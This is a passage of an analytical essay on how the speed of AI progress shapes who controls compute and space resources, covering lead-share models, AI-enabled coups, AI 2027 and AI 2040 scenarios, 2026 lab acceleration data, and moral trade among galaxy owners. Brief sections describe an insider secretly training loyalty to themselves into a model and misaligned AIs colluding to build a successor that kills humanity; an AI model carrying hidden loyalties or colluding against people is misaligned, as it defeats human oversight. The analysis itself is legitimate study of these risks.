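Which column applies depends on who can give orders to whom. Five American AI companies count as five parties if they compete freely, but as one if the US government can command them all. One reader of the *AI 2040* announcement was surprised that the government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario. The reader pointed to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, and expected presidential candidates to compete to offer simple answers to public anger about AI. Such a takeover could concentrate a dispersed frontier in weeks, without any change in the technology.

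### What a six-month lead is worth

A simple model shows how speed changes the value of a lead. Two factions develop AI along the same path, with one six months behind the other. Each one's power is proportional to its *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing it can do multiplied by how efficiently its software uses it. If effective compute doubles every *T* months, the leader has *r* = 2^(6/*T*) times as much as the follower, and its share of their combined power is

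*r* ÷ (*r* + 1)

If the follower is six months behind the leader and effective compute doubles every year, *r* is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, and the leader holds 59% of the power. With the same lag but compute doubling every month, *r* is 64 and the leader holds 98%.

| Time to double | Leader's compute relative to a follower's | Leader's share against one follower | Leader's share against ten followers |
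|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 59% | 12% |
| 6 months | 2 times | 67% | 17% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 80% | 29% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% | 86% |

The last column assumes ten separate followers, all six months behind. At the yearly pace, they outweigh the leader seven to one if they act together. At the monthly pace, the leader outweighs all ten combined, and matching it would take 64 followers. Many competitors therefore protect much better against a slow leader than against a fast one.

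A lead can also become more valuable without growing any longer, if progress speeds up. If both factions have been doubling their effective compute every year, a leader who is six months ahead has 59% of the total. If progress speeds up to a doubling every month once a faction reaches a certain point, the leader's share will have risen to 98% by the time the follower reaches that point. A modest gap today is therefore a poor guide to the gap during an intelligence explosion.

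A side's share of compute can differ from its share of power. If each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of power, the Nash division in the earlier example, where a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units, would be 57 to 43 at the yearly pace and 89 to 11 at the monthly pace.

The model leaves out several things that could matter more than the doubling time, including theft and alliances. A follower that copied the leader's AI model would close the software gap in a day, though it would still need chips to run it. Two followers who joined forces would have 59% of the power at the yearly pace and 3% at the monthly pace.

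Nuclear weapons are probably the most important omission. A state with 2% of the effective compute may still have hundreds of warheads. If it could threaten to destroy everything both sides value, the Nash division would be even, however far behind the state was in AI. The threat works only while the leader can't disable the warheads or shoot them down, and a superintelligence might find a way to do either. That would give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

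Power also may not be proportional to compute. If it grew with the square root of compute, a faction with 64 times its rival's compute would have eight times its rival's power, or 89% of the total. But if the outcome depended on one invention, such as a reliable missile defence, whoever got it first might win even if their lead were very small.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old pace. An army with weapons ten years more advanced than its enemy's has a large advantage but doesn't always win. By this comparison, the lead may be less decisive than the 98% implies, which is a reason not to take the model's percentages too literally.

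### Software, chips and factories

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what the AIs improve: only AI software, software and chip technology, or both of those and the whole industrial base that produces chips and energy. Each kind would give power to different people.

In a software explosion, AIs discover better algorithms and training methods and run them in existing data centres. A company can copy a new program to all its machines as soon as the program works. Growth could therefore be very fast, and the company could keep much of it secret because it wouldn't need help from suppliers or permission from other countries. This kind of explosion is the most likely to leave the decision about compute to one company or the government that controls it.

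If progress also needs better chips, more parties have something to bargain with. A few firms, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, can make the most advanced chips and memory, and they depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Any of these firms, or their governments, could demand a share of the compute in return for cooperating. New chips also take months to make, so rivals would have more time to respond.

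An industrial explosion begins when robots can build more robots, along with chip plants, mines and power stations. It would probably start more slowly than a software explosion, because a factory takes longer to build than a program takes to copy, but it has far more room to grow and is easy to see from a satellite. The country with the best AI models might not do best at this stage. A critic of *AI 2040* guesses that the United States is about eight months ahead of China in model quality, but lists many things that China makes more of, including batteries, solar panels, power plants, transformers, industrial robots, humanoid robots and most metals. An eight-month lead could give America nearly everything if software decides the contest, but China might end up with more if factories decide it.

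A lead in software alone might also disappear. If two companies have the same number of chips and one makes its software 64 times as efficient in six months, its share of their combined effective computing power climbs from 50% to 98%. If it then reaches the limit of what software can do on those chips, and its rival makes the same discoveries six months later, its share falls back to 50%. Any lasting effect depends on what the leader did while ahead. It might have sabotaged the rival's data centres, persuaded a government to shut them down, or used its better AI to start an industry that kept growing.

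An industrial explosion could eventually become just as fast. If energy supply doubled every month, which Shulman thinks is possible, a country that started six months late would again have one sixty-fourth as much energy as the leader.

### How space could make a lead permanent

On Earth, even a large industrial lead might not last. Shulman estimates that the planet can sustain at most about 10¹⁶ watts of energy use. A country that had filled its own territory with power plants could grow further only by taking somebody else's land or sea. Meanwhile, its rivals would fill their own territory, and after a few months the countries would differ mainly in how much territory and sunlight they had.

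Space has no borders of this kind. The Sun gives off about 40 billion times as much power as the Earth can sustain, so an industry would have to double about 35 times to grow from the Earth's limit to the Sun's whole output. At one doubling a month, this takes about three years. If a rival starts six months later and grows at the same rate, the leader will still have 64 times as much industry when all the sunlight is in use, and will be collecting 98% of it. After that, neither can grow except by taking sunlight from the other, so the leader would keep its share for as long as it could defend it.

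If industry doubled only once a year, filling the solar system would take 35 years, and the leader would end up with 59%. The rival would also have decades to negotiate or find a faster way to build.

Rivals could try to stop this while the leader's space industry was small. The first factories in orbit would depend on launch sites, spare parts and control centres on Earth, which missiles can reach. A year or two later, most of the leader's industry might be tens of millions of kilometres away. A nuclear war could still destroy the leader's cities, so some deterrence would remain, but rivals could no longer hope to destroy the industry that made the leader strong. Weaker powers should therefore want a treaty on space before anyone builds the first self-replicating factory there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes races to grab resources beyond Earth among the developments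 that could force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

In a race to other galaxies, a short head start gives little advantage by itself. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a ship travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive some 23,000 years before one travelling at 99%. A rival that left six months late with a slightly faster ship would still get there first. But a faction with 98% of the Sun's output could build the faster ships, and could probably stop its rival from launching any. A temporary lead is therefore more likely to decide who gets the galaxies through control of the solar system than through an earlier launch.

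### Small groups inside the winning faction

The calculations so far treat a country or a company as one party, but its members might not share in what it wins, because a small group could seize control of it first.

Overthrowing a government has always required many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and clerks can refuse to process orders. If AIs do the work of soldiers and clerks, a few people who control the AIs may no longer need anybody else. Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AIs that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train loyalty to themselves into a model that the army later uses. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers better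 than any opponent.

Fast progress makes the last of these much easier. Suppose a company releases each model three months after its own staff begin using it. The staff's AI will be ahead of the public's by a factor of only about 1.2 in effective compute if effective compute doubles every year, but by a factor of eight if it doubles every month. *AI 2040* recommends limiting the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and the ones they release. Even the critic who thinks the scenario's central deal is badly flawed supports this.

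A coup could make the division of compute far more unequal than any contest between countries could. If the United States took 98% of everything and shared it equally, 340 million Americans would get about 58 galaxies each. If ten people had taken control of the country first, each would get almost 2 billion galaxies.

### Whether fast progress means one decision-maker

In the model, the leader's share of power depends on how far behind the follower is, divided by the doubling time. Fast progress therefore leads to one decision-maker and slow progress to bargaining only if followers stay equally far behind in both cases. If every discovery leaked within a week, the leader would have just 54% of the power even with monthly doubling. If a follower were almost seven years behind, the leader would have 99% with yearly doubling.

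Slow progress can also lead to a single decision-maker. Companies may merge, a government may gradually take control of all the data centres in its territory, or one member may gain control of an international body set up to supervise AI. Slow progress gives more time both to people seeking control and to those resisting them.

The number of decision-makers also doesn't determine how equal the shares are. A single winner could keep everything or order equal shares for everyone. A group of negotiators could divide the universe according to their power, or could agree on an equal rule because each feared ending up the weakest.

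That fear is the best reason to expect slow progress to make the distribution more equal. When two factions each have an even chance of taking the lead, each expects half of the total, so neither expects to lose anything by accepting a rule that promises each of them half. Once one faction is six months ahead at the monthly pace, it can expect 89 units out of 100 and will no longer want the rule. Slow progress leaves more time to reach a deal while nobody knows who would lose. But the commitment problem remains, and a long delay gives the eventual leader more chances to break the deal.

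The more reliable difference is how much depends on a few people's character. Suppose three factions in ten would share whatever they controlled equally with everyone on Earth, and the other seven would share nothing. If one faction wins everything and each is equally likely to win, an ordinary person has a 30% chance of getting two and a half galaxies and a 70% chance of getting none. If the ten factions divide the universe equally, that person gets three quarters of a galaxy for certain. The average is the same, but anyone with diminishing preferences should much prefer the second arrangement. People with linear preferences would be indifferent unless they thought generous factions were more or less likely to win than the others.

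### Scenarios of a fast race and a slow deal

The AI Futures Project has published a detailed scenario of each kind. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research while a Chinese rival steals one of its models and stays some months behind. Near the end, OpenBrain's AIs make about a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead equals almost nine years of progress at the old pace.

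*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down long enough to build an AI it can trust, and a small committee of executives and officials controls it. This is close to the fast and concentrated case, since everyone else's share of compute depends on what the committee decides. In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. The American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and they agree to build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves the AIs' interests and eventually kills humanity.

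In a follow-up written by a forum user, people survive, and Consensus-1 rules the Earth and limits the American AI to 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese AI to 50%. A robotic police force punishes anyone who takes more than the treaty allows. Human institutions distribute the remaining quarter, for example by selling companies the right to mine asteroids. That quarter would be 5 billion galaxies, or about 0.6 per living person if divided equally, but under this system they would go to whoever could pay.

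One reader doubted that ownership would still mean much at such a scale, and thought today's ways of acquiring compute or sabotaging competitors would work for only a few more doublings. The reply was that an AI owns resources once it has enough military force to stop others from taking them. By that definition, the percentages would depend on the balance of force and would last only as long as Consensus-1 could beat anyone who challenged them.

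This story is useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that fast progress must produce one winner. Two parties that can badly damage each other have a reason to split the universe, even after an extremely fast race. Neither AI in the story is aligned with people, so the story can't show how an aligned superintelligence would behave. But if aligned AIs acting for two governments made a similar deal, anyone whom neither government cared about would still be left out.

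*AI 2040*, with its ten-year delay, describes the slow path, though only slow compared with *AI 2027*. According to a footnote, average wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. If power grew at the same rate, a faction six months behind its only rival would have 43% of their combined power, which is close enough to parity for it to bargain seriously.

The deal depends on what the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China can each see how the other uses its AI chips, and either can destroy the other's chips if it is willing to lose its own. Companies must reveal how they train their models. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators think this is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until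 both countries ban this kind of AI. In general, countries prohibit whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

The critic objects that this is barely a deal, because the two governments would learn a great deal about each other's AI projects and then be free to fight over what they find. Real agreements restrict what the parties can bargain about. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. *AI 2040* has no such procedure for disagreements between countries, and the critic doubts that one exists. Beijing would tend to reject rules that Washington liked, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

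The threat to destroy compute might also be less balanced than it looks. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips, and American leaders would know this before they signed. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a panel of experts who disagreed with each other would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. Either side might also use the weapon for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

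One of the scenario's writers replied that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that openness plus mutual vulnerability would still be safer than the present situation. This seems right as a defence of the plan's safety measures, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how equal shares would come about. If China and the United States settle the rules for training AI by threatening each other, they would presumably settle the ownership of 20 billion galaxies in the same way, and each could demand far more than its population would justify. The scenario is a recommendation, so it doesn't have to show that governments would choose equal tickets, but it does need to give some reason to expect that they would stick to that choice.

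The deal could even give a small group new opportunities to take power, because governments would have physical access to nearly everything people did with AI. According to the critic, the plan limits AI computing with guaranteed privacy to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips but allows up to 100 billion without it, so about a millionth of the total would be fully private. The scenario's author replied that the plan makes abuse harder by putting leading AI in more companies and countries and letting the public see how companies train it. Another commenter argued that for every plan that spreads power there is a nearly identical one that leaves power with the people carrying it out, and that they will always prefer the second. This claim is too strong, since constitutions have sometimes restrained the people who wrote them, but it is right to worry that the people carrying out a plan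 will keep the power for themselves.

### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures that help show which row of the table applies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how companies allocate their compute. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

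*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), explains how Anthropic got these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. "Leading" means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

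This index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, though Claude's help with the other tasks could easily make the true speed-up larger. The figure also doesn't show whether AI progress is concentrated, because a rival might have automated just as much.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed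 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Doubling the pace would not be enough to put the world in the fast row. If effective compute had been doubling every 12 months and now doubled every six, the share of power held by a leader six months ahead would rise from 59% to 67%. For that share to reach 98%, effective compute would have to double every month, 12 times the original pace. METR's report is worrying because it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full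 recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors, less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult programming tasks for the software that runs models. OpenAI says that humans are still central to its research.

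The forum user Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's data should make people doubt METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, a doubling of progress at one company ought to show up at the other. This is a reasonable objection, though researchers may be running better experiments, not more. Or they may not have enough chips to run more. In that case, a software-only intelligence explosion would be slower than many people expect, and whoever owned the most chips would have the advantage.

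Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in a late November interview, quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Perhaps both are true, if AI's help has offset something else that was slowing progress. The October report relied on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but things may have changed in the weeks between them.

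Progress can accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began growing 90% faster in April 2024. That was almost two years before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason before answering and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A new acceleration might also come from a better method and end when that method stops producing gains.

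The speed of AI progress is also partly a choice. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if they do. The model suggests that a selfish leader would want to keep going, because if everyone slowed from monthly to yearly doubling, the share of power held by a leader six months ahead would fall from 98% to 59%. The author who defended *AI 2040* likewise expects whichever country is falling behind to be keener on a deal.

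### Who was near the front in late 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models of roughly comparable ability. The best downloadable models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind. If the critic's guess of eight months is right for China as a whole, the model would give the United States 61% of the two countries' combined power with power doubling every year, and more than 99% with it doubling every month. The lag is therefore compatible with either a negotiated division or an imposed one, depending on how fast AI improves from here.

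These comparisons may understate the real gap, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while before releasing them. The gap between released models could stay at eight months while the gap between unreleased models grew.

Models that anyone can download spread knowledge more widely than power. A small country could run one without an American company's permission, but running a thousand copies takes a thousand times as much compute as running one. If AIs do most of the research, manufacturing and fighting, the country's chips will limit how many AIs it can use.

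Ownership of chips is much more concentrated than knowledge of how to build AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) examined 500 large computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies owned around 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and companies have built a great deal since. If the true proportions are similar, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, and most other countries have very little.

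On these figures, an American government that could direct its companies would start in the concentrated column regardless of software progress. If it couldn't direct them, several companies would each have enough chips to bargain for themselves. Either way, most other countries would have little computing power to bargain with, and would have to rely on their place in the supply chain, their nuclear weapons or the generosity of others.

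## Trade after the division

People and countries that receive little compute could trade what they have, if the law allows it. If trade moved compute to whoever valued it most, the initial division might hardly matter.

Suppose Nadia and Omar each own one star near the Sun and two distant galaxies. Nadia wants to stay close to her family, so a nearby star is worth 100 distant galaxies to her. Omar wants to create as many happy minds as possible and doesn't care where they live, so a star is worth almost nothing to him compared with a galaxy, which has billions of stars. If Nadia swaps both her galaxies for Omar's star, she will have two nearby stars and he will have four galaxies. Each will own roughly twice as much as before, by their own values.

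Omar would get the galaxies even if the initial division were much more unequal. If Nadia owned all four galaxies and Omar owned only two nearby stars, she would still trade him all the galaxies for one of his stars. But if Omar owned nothing, he would have nothing to offer, and Nadia might leave the galaxies empty. Trade can make up for an unequal division only when the poorer party has something the richer one wants.

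Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a hypothetical auction of everything in space. Most bidders are "easygoers", who want a good life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" have equally large ambitions that conflict with the bodhisattvas' goal, such as keeping space pristine or filling it with copies of themselves. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby stars but leave distant galaxies cheap.

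Suppose the easygoers start with 90% of everything, the rivals with 9% and the bodhisattvas with 1%. If the easygoers sell all their distant galaxies, the bodhisattvas could end up with about 10% of the galaxies, or 2 billion instead of 200 million. The rivals would still have nine times as many as the bodhisattvas. Trade therefore greatly helps people who want distant galaxies when most owners don't, but it doesn't change the balance between two groups that both want as many as they can get.

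*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains a rough guess that implies the same tenfold gain for altruists. The gain would be smaller if wealth and reflection gave many more people linear preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to keep trading for other reasons. Some people will want rocky planets to live on, others will want beautiful regions to preserve, and some will be more willing than others to wait for resources. Cautious owners might sell a galaxy so distant that aliens could already have settled it.

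### Trading over right and wrong

People can also trade because they disagree about morality. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important. Even opponents can make such trades. If two people are about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control, both may prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

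Owners of galaxies could make similar deals. If one values only pleasure and another mainly values wisdom, they might agree to fill both galaxies with people who are very happy and very wise. However, Forethought points out that two owners with linear preferences can at most double what they get this way. Each could have had one ideal galaxy without a deal, and even a perfect compromise gives each only two. For 100 owners to gain a hundredfold, they would need one way of life that was nearly ideal by all their standards, and such a way of life probably doesn't exist.

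Similar views can make trade harder. As MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, two people who worship different gods would probably find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with each other.

Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Superintelligent inspectors could solve the first problem, but even Paul may not know what he would otherwise have done. Ord adds that people might start behaving badly to get something in return for stopping. Someone who doesn't care about animals could take up eating meat for this reason, and the owner of a galaxy could announce plans for something much worse.

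In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) surveyed 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election about moral trades in which political opponents, or people on opposite sides of the abortion debate, would redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to the idea. People with stronger views were less willing, and their main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word. Many also disliked putting a price on their principles. Giving up a donation is very different from giving up a galaxy, but the reluctance of people with stronger views is discouraging, because the agreement of people with strong views about distant galaxies would matter most.

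### Something everyone values a little

Owners with linear preferences can gain far more by pooling resources for something they all value. Forethought describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each most wants to fill it with simulated copies of themselves and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. They all also value civilizations of happy people, but each values a galaxy used this way only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own copies.

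If everyone acts alone, everyone makes copies and gets a value of 1. If they all agree to create happy civilizations instead, each of the million galaxies is worth 0.001 to every owner, so even very selfish owners each get a value of 1,000. The happy civilizations are a *moral public good*, meaning that many people value them wherever they exist and whoever creates them.

Forethought also works through an example with money. There is $100 trillion to spend, and each person's satisfaction is

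√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what they spend on their own comforts, *y* is what they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is what everybody together spends on the shared good. Preferences for comforts are therefore diminishing, while those for copies and the shared good are linear.

| Who has the money | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
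| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on copies adds 0.025 to a person's satisfaction, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹². But if 10 billion people agree to spend a dollar each on the shared good, the combined $10 billion adds 0.05 to each person's satisfaction. The agreement is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion people join. Dividing the money equally therefore makes no difference to the shared good unless people can also act together.

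### Why promises may not be enough

In the example with a million galaxies, any owner can do slightly better by cheating. An owner who makes copies while everyone else creates happy civilizations gets about 1,000 from the others' galaxies and another 1 from their own, instead of the 0.001 their own would add if they kept the agreement. Everyone has the same reason to cheat, and if they all do, they are back to a value of 1 each. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*.

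A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove the temptation to free-ride, because any one refusal would block the deal. But one stubborn or confused person in a million could also block it. If the contract requires only 90% to sign, people can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Forethought works through an example of such a contract in which 100 million people could each give up $1, and each values a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.001% of a dollar spent on themselves. If the contract took effect, each signer would get $900 worth of value for $1, yet it would have only a 0.001% chance of getting enough signatures. If they valued the shared good a hundred times as much, the chance would be 99%.

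Superintelligent advisers could write better contracts, but they might also help people avoid contributing. Someone who expected a contract could alter their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good. Nobody would then expect them to contribute, and their former self would still have got what it wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to contribute.

For these reasons, Forethought thinks a government with the power to tax is the best available solution. A tax has drawbacks, because it forces people to pay for things they don't value, and a majority may choose badly, for instance by voting to punish wrongdoers excessively. Voters might also prefer to cooperate with people like themselves. If a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to the world, a pact with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as a pact with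 10 billion people.

A tax might also change less than the example suggests. If people always devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to moral causes, as many seem to do now, they won't give more under a pact that makes each contribution achieve more. Some people whose selfish wants are easily satisfied may need no pact. A dictator who wanted only one unit of resources for personal use might spend everything else on the shared good, whereas 8 billion people with the same wants would first use 8 billion units on themselves.

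Forethought suggests that evidential cooperation in large worlds might lead even a selfish dictator to support the shared good. If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of beings who reason much as the dictator does but are too far away to interact with the dictator or each other. On one theory of rational choice, the dictator should treat choosing the shared good as evidence that these beings will choose it too, and count what they create as a benefit of the choice. This would remove the temptation to cheat, but it depends on a disputed theory and on the dictator accepting it, so it would be unwise to put a dictator in charge in the hope that it works.

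### Owners too large to join

The size of people's shares determines whether they have any reason to join a pact. An owner with a fraction *s* of all resources can get a value of *s* by spending them on copies. If everyone puts all their resources into the shared good, that owner gets *m* instead, where *m* is how much they value the shared good compared with copies. They gain only if *m* is greater than *s*.

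If *m* is one thousandth, everybody gains under equal shares among 8 billion people. But an owner with more than a thousandth of the universe would lose by giving up everything. An owner with half of it would contribute at most about a thousandth of that half, even if nobody else would contribute otherwise, so nearly half the universe would go to one person's copies. The others could try to tax this owner, but that would be hard if the owner had got that much by being powerful.

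This is a good argument for equal shares over shares weighted by power, at least for people with linear preferences. It doesn't require an equal share for everyone, however, because 10,000 equal owners would each have a ten-thousandth of the universe and would all gain from the same pact. It also matters who makes decisions inside a faction. If the United States and China each took half and their leaders kept control, there would be two owners, and neither would have much reason to cooperate on anything it valued less than half as much as its own projects. If both governments divided their halves among their citizens, there would be about 1.75 billion owners.

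### Whether people would come to want the same things

The first division would matter much less if everyone eventually reached the same values and acted on them, because one owner would then use the universe as 8 billion owners would. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this, and so thought that even a global dictatorship might turn out well.

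MacAskill and Moorhouse are sceptical themselves. People now agree on the importance of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure above all and someone who values getting what they want will have much less in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

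Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890, its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Owners of separate galaxies would face much less pressure of this kind.

If there are objective moral truths, superintelligent advisers might discover them. But the truths could strike most people as alien, and people might refuse to listen or fail to act on what they hear. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people who start with different moral views would come to agree. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them with the least energy. Many people may ask their advisers only how to get more of what they already want, much as politicians usually choose advisers who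 share their outlook.

These are strong reasons to doubt that everyone will agree completely, but trade doesn't require complete agreement. A pact to pay for a shared good works if people have a little in common, and an auction can give a small minority most of what it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a nearly ideal future is that some people reach the right values and then trade with everyone else. MacAskill once thought that humanity, if it survived, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. He now estimates 5–10%.

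### How many owners are enough

If the future depends on a few people with the right values, there must be enough owners to include some of those people. In the auction that Forethought describes, the value of the future equals the bodhisattvas' share of the distant galaxies. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a group of ten randomly chosen owners will probably include neither, and the distant galaxies will go to waste. A million randomly chosen owners will include about 100 of each, and the bodhisattvas will get about half the distant galaxies.

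Having more owners also raises the chance that one of them is dangerous. Forethought considers "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything, perhaps by triggering a vacuum collapse that spreads at the speed of light. The table shows the expected share of the possible value for different numbers of owners, first without destroyers and then with one destroyer per million people.

| Owners | Value without destroyers | Value with destroyers |
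|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0% |

More owners could also help people think better. A lone ruler surrounded by flatterers and obedient AIs may never hear a serious objection, while even ten people of equal standing can challenge one another. A larger group is more likely to include someone who will defend an unusual idea that others would accept if they understood it, or who will ask an AI to search millions of moral views for insights. Forethought expects this benefit to continue up to about 10,000 owners.

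Forethought estimates that the best number of owners is between 10,000 and a million, but thinks the true figure is probably higher because the calculation leaves out fairness and the way ruthless people tend to gain power. The calculation also assumes that owners differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Ten executives who seized power together would probably be much less varied than ten strangers.

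Forethought's lowest guess for the frequency of destroyers is one in 100 million, which would still mean 80 of them among 8 billion people. An equal division would therefore be disastrous if a single owner could destroy everything and nobody could stop them. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because others could refuse to let a dangerous owner leave the solar system without reliable safeguards. If the safeguards work, 8 billion owners do about as well in this model as a million randomly chosen ones, so the case for including everyone else has to rest on fairness or on their own interests.

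### Threats between owners

Trade can make the owners of a divided universe better off, but threats could undo the gains. An owner who doesn't care about animals might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering animals unless a neighbour who does care hands over a galaxy. The neighbour then has to give up the galaxy or let the animals suffer, and would be better off if the other owner had never existed.

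Even if people rarely carried out their threats, the damage could be enormous. Suppose owners spend 99% of the universe's resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats. If suffering is 100 times as bad as the happiness that the same resources could produce is good, the future is slightly worse than nothing (99 − 100 = −1). MacAskill and Moorhouse think that many moral views give bad things extra weight in this way. They add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people.

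Equal shares would give every owner enough energy to make a terrible threat. Shares weighted by power would leave fewer people able to do this, but each could threaten greater harm and might have gained their power by threatening others. A well-enforced ban on torture would help in both cases, but it wouldn't stop an owner from threatening something legal, such as leaving a galaxy empty forever, to extort payment from someone who wants it full of life.

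Cooperation doesn't solve the problem of threats and could make it worse, because once a million people have agreed to pay for something they all value, one threat against it puts pressure on all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since those who expect to gain from making them have a reason to object. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that people who do are reluctant to publish because drawing attention to the subject may make threats more likely.

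### Owners who only want to grow

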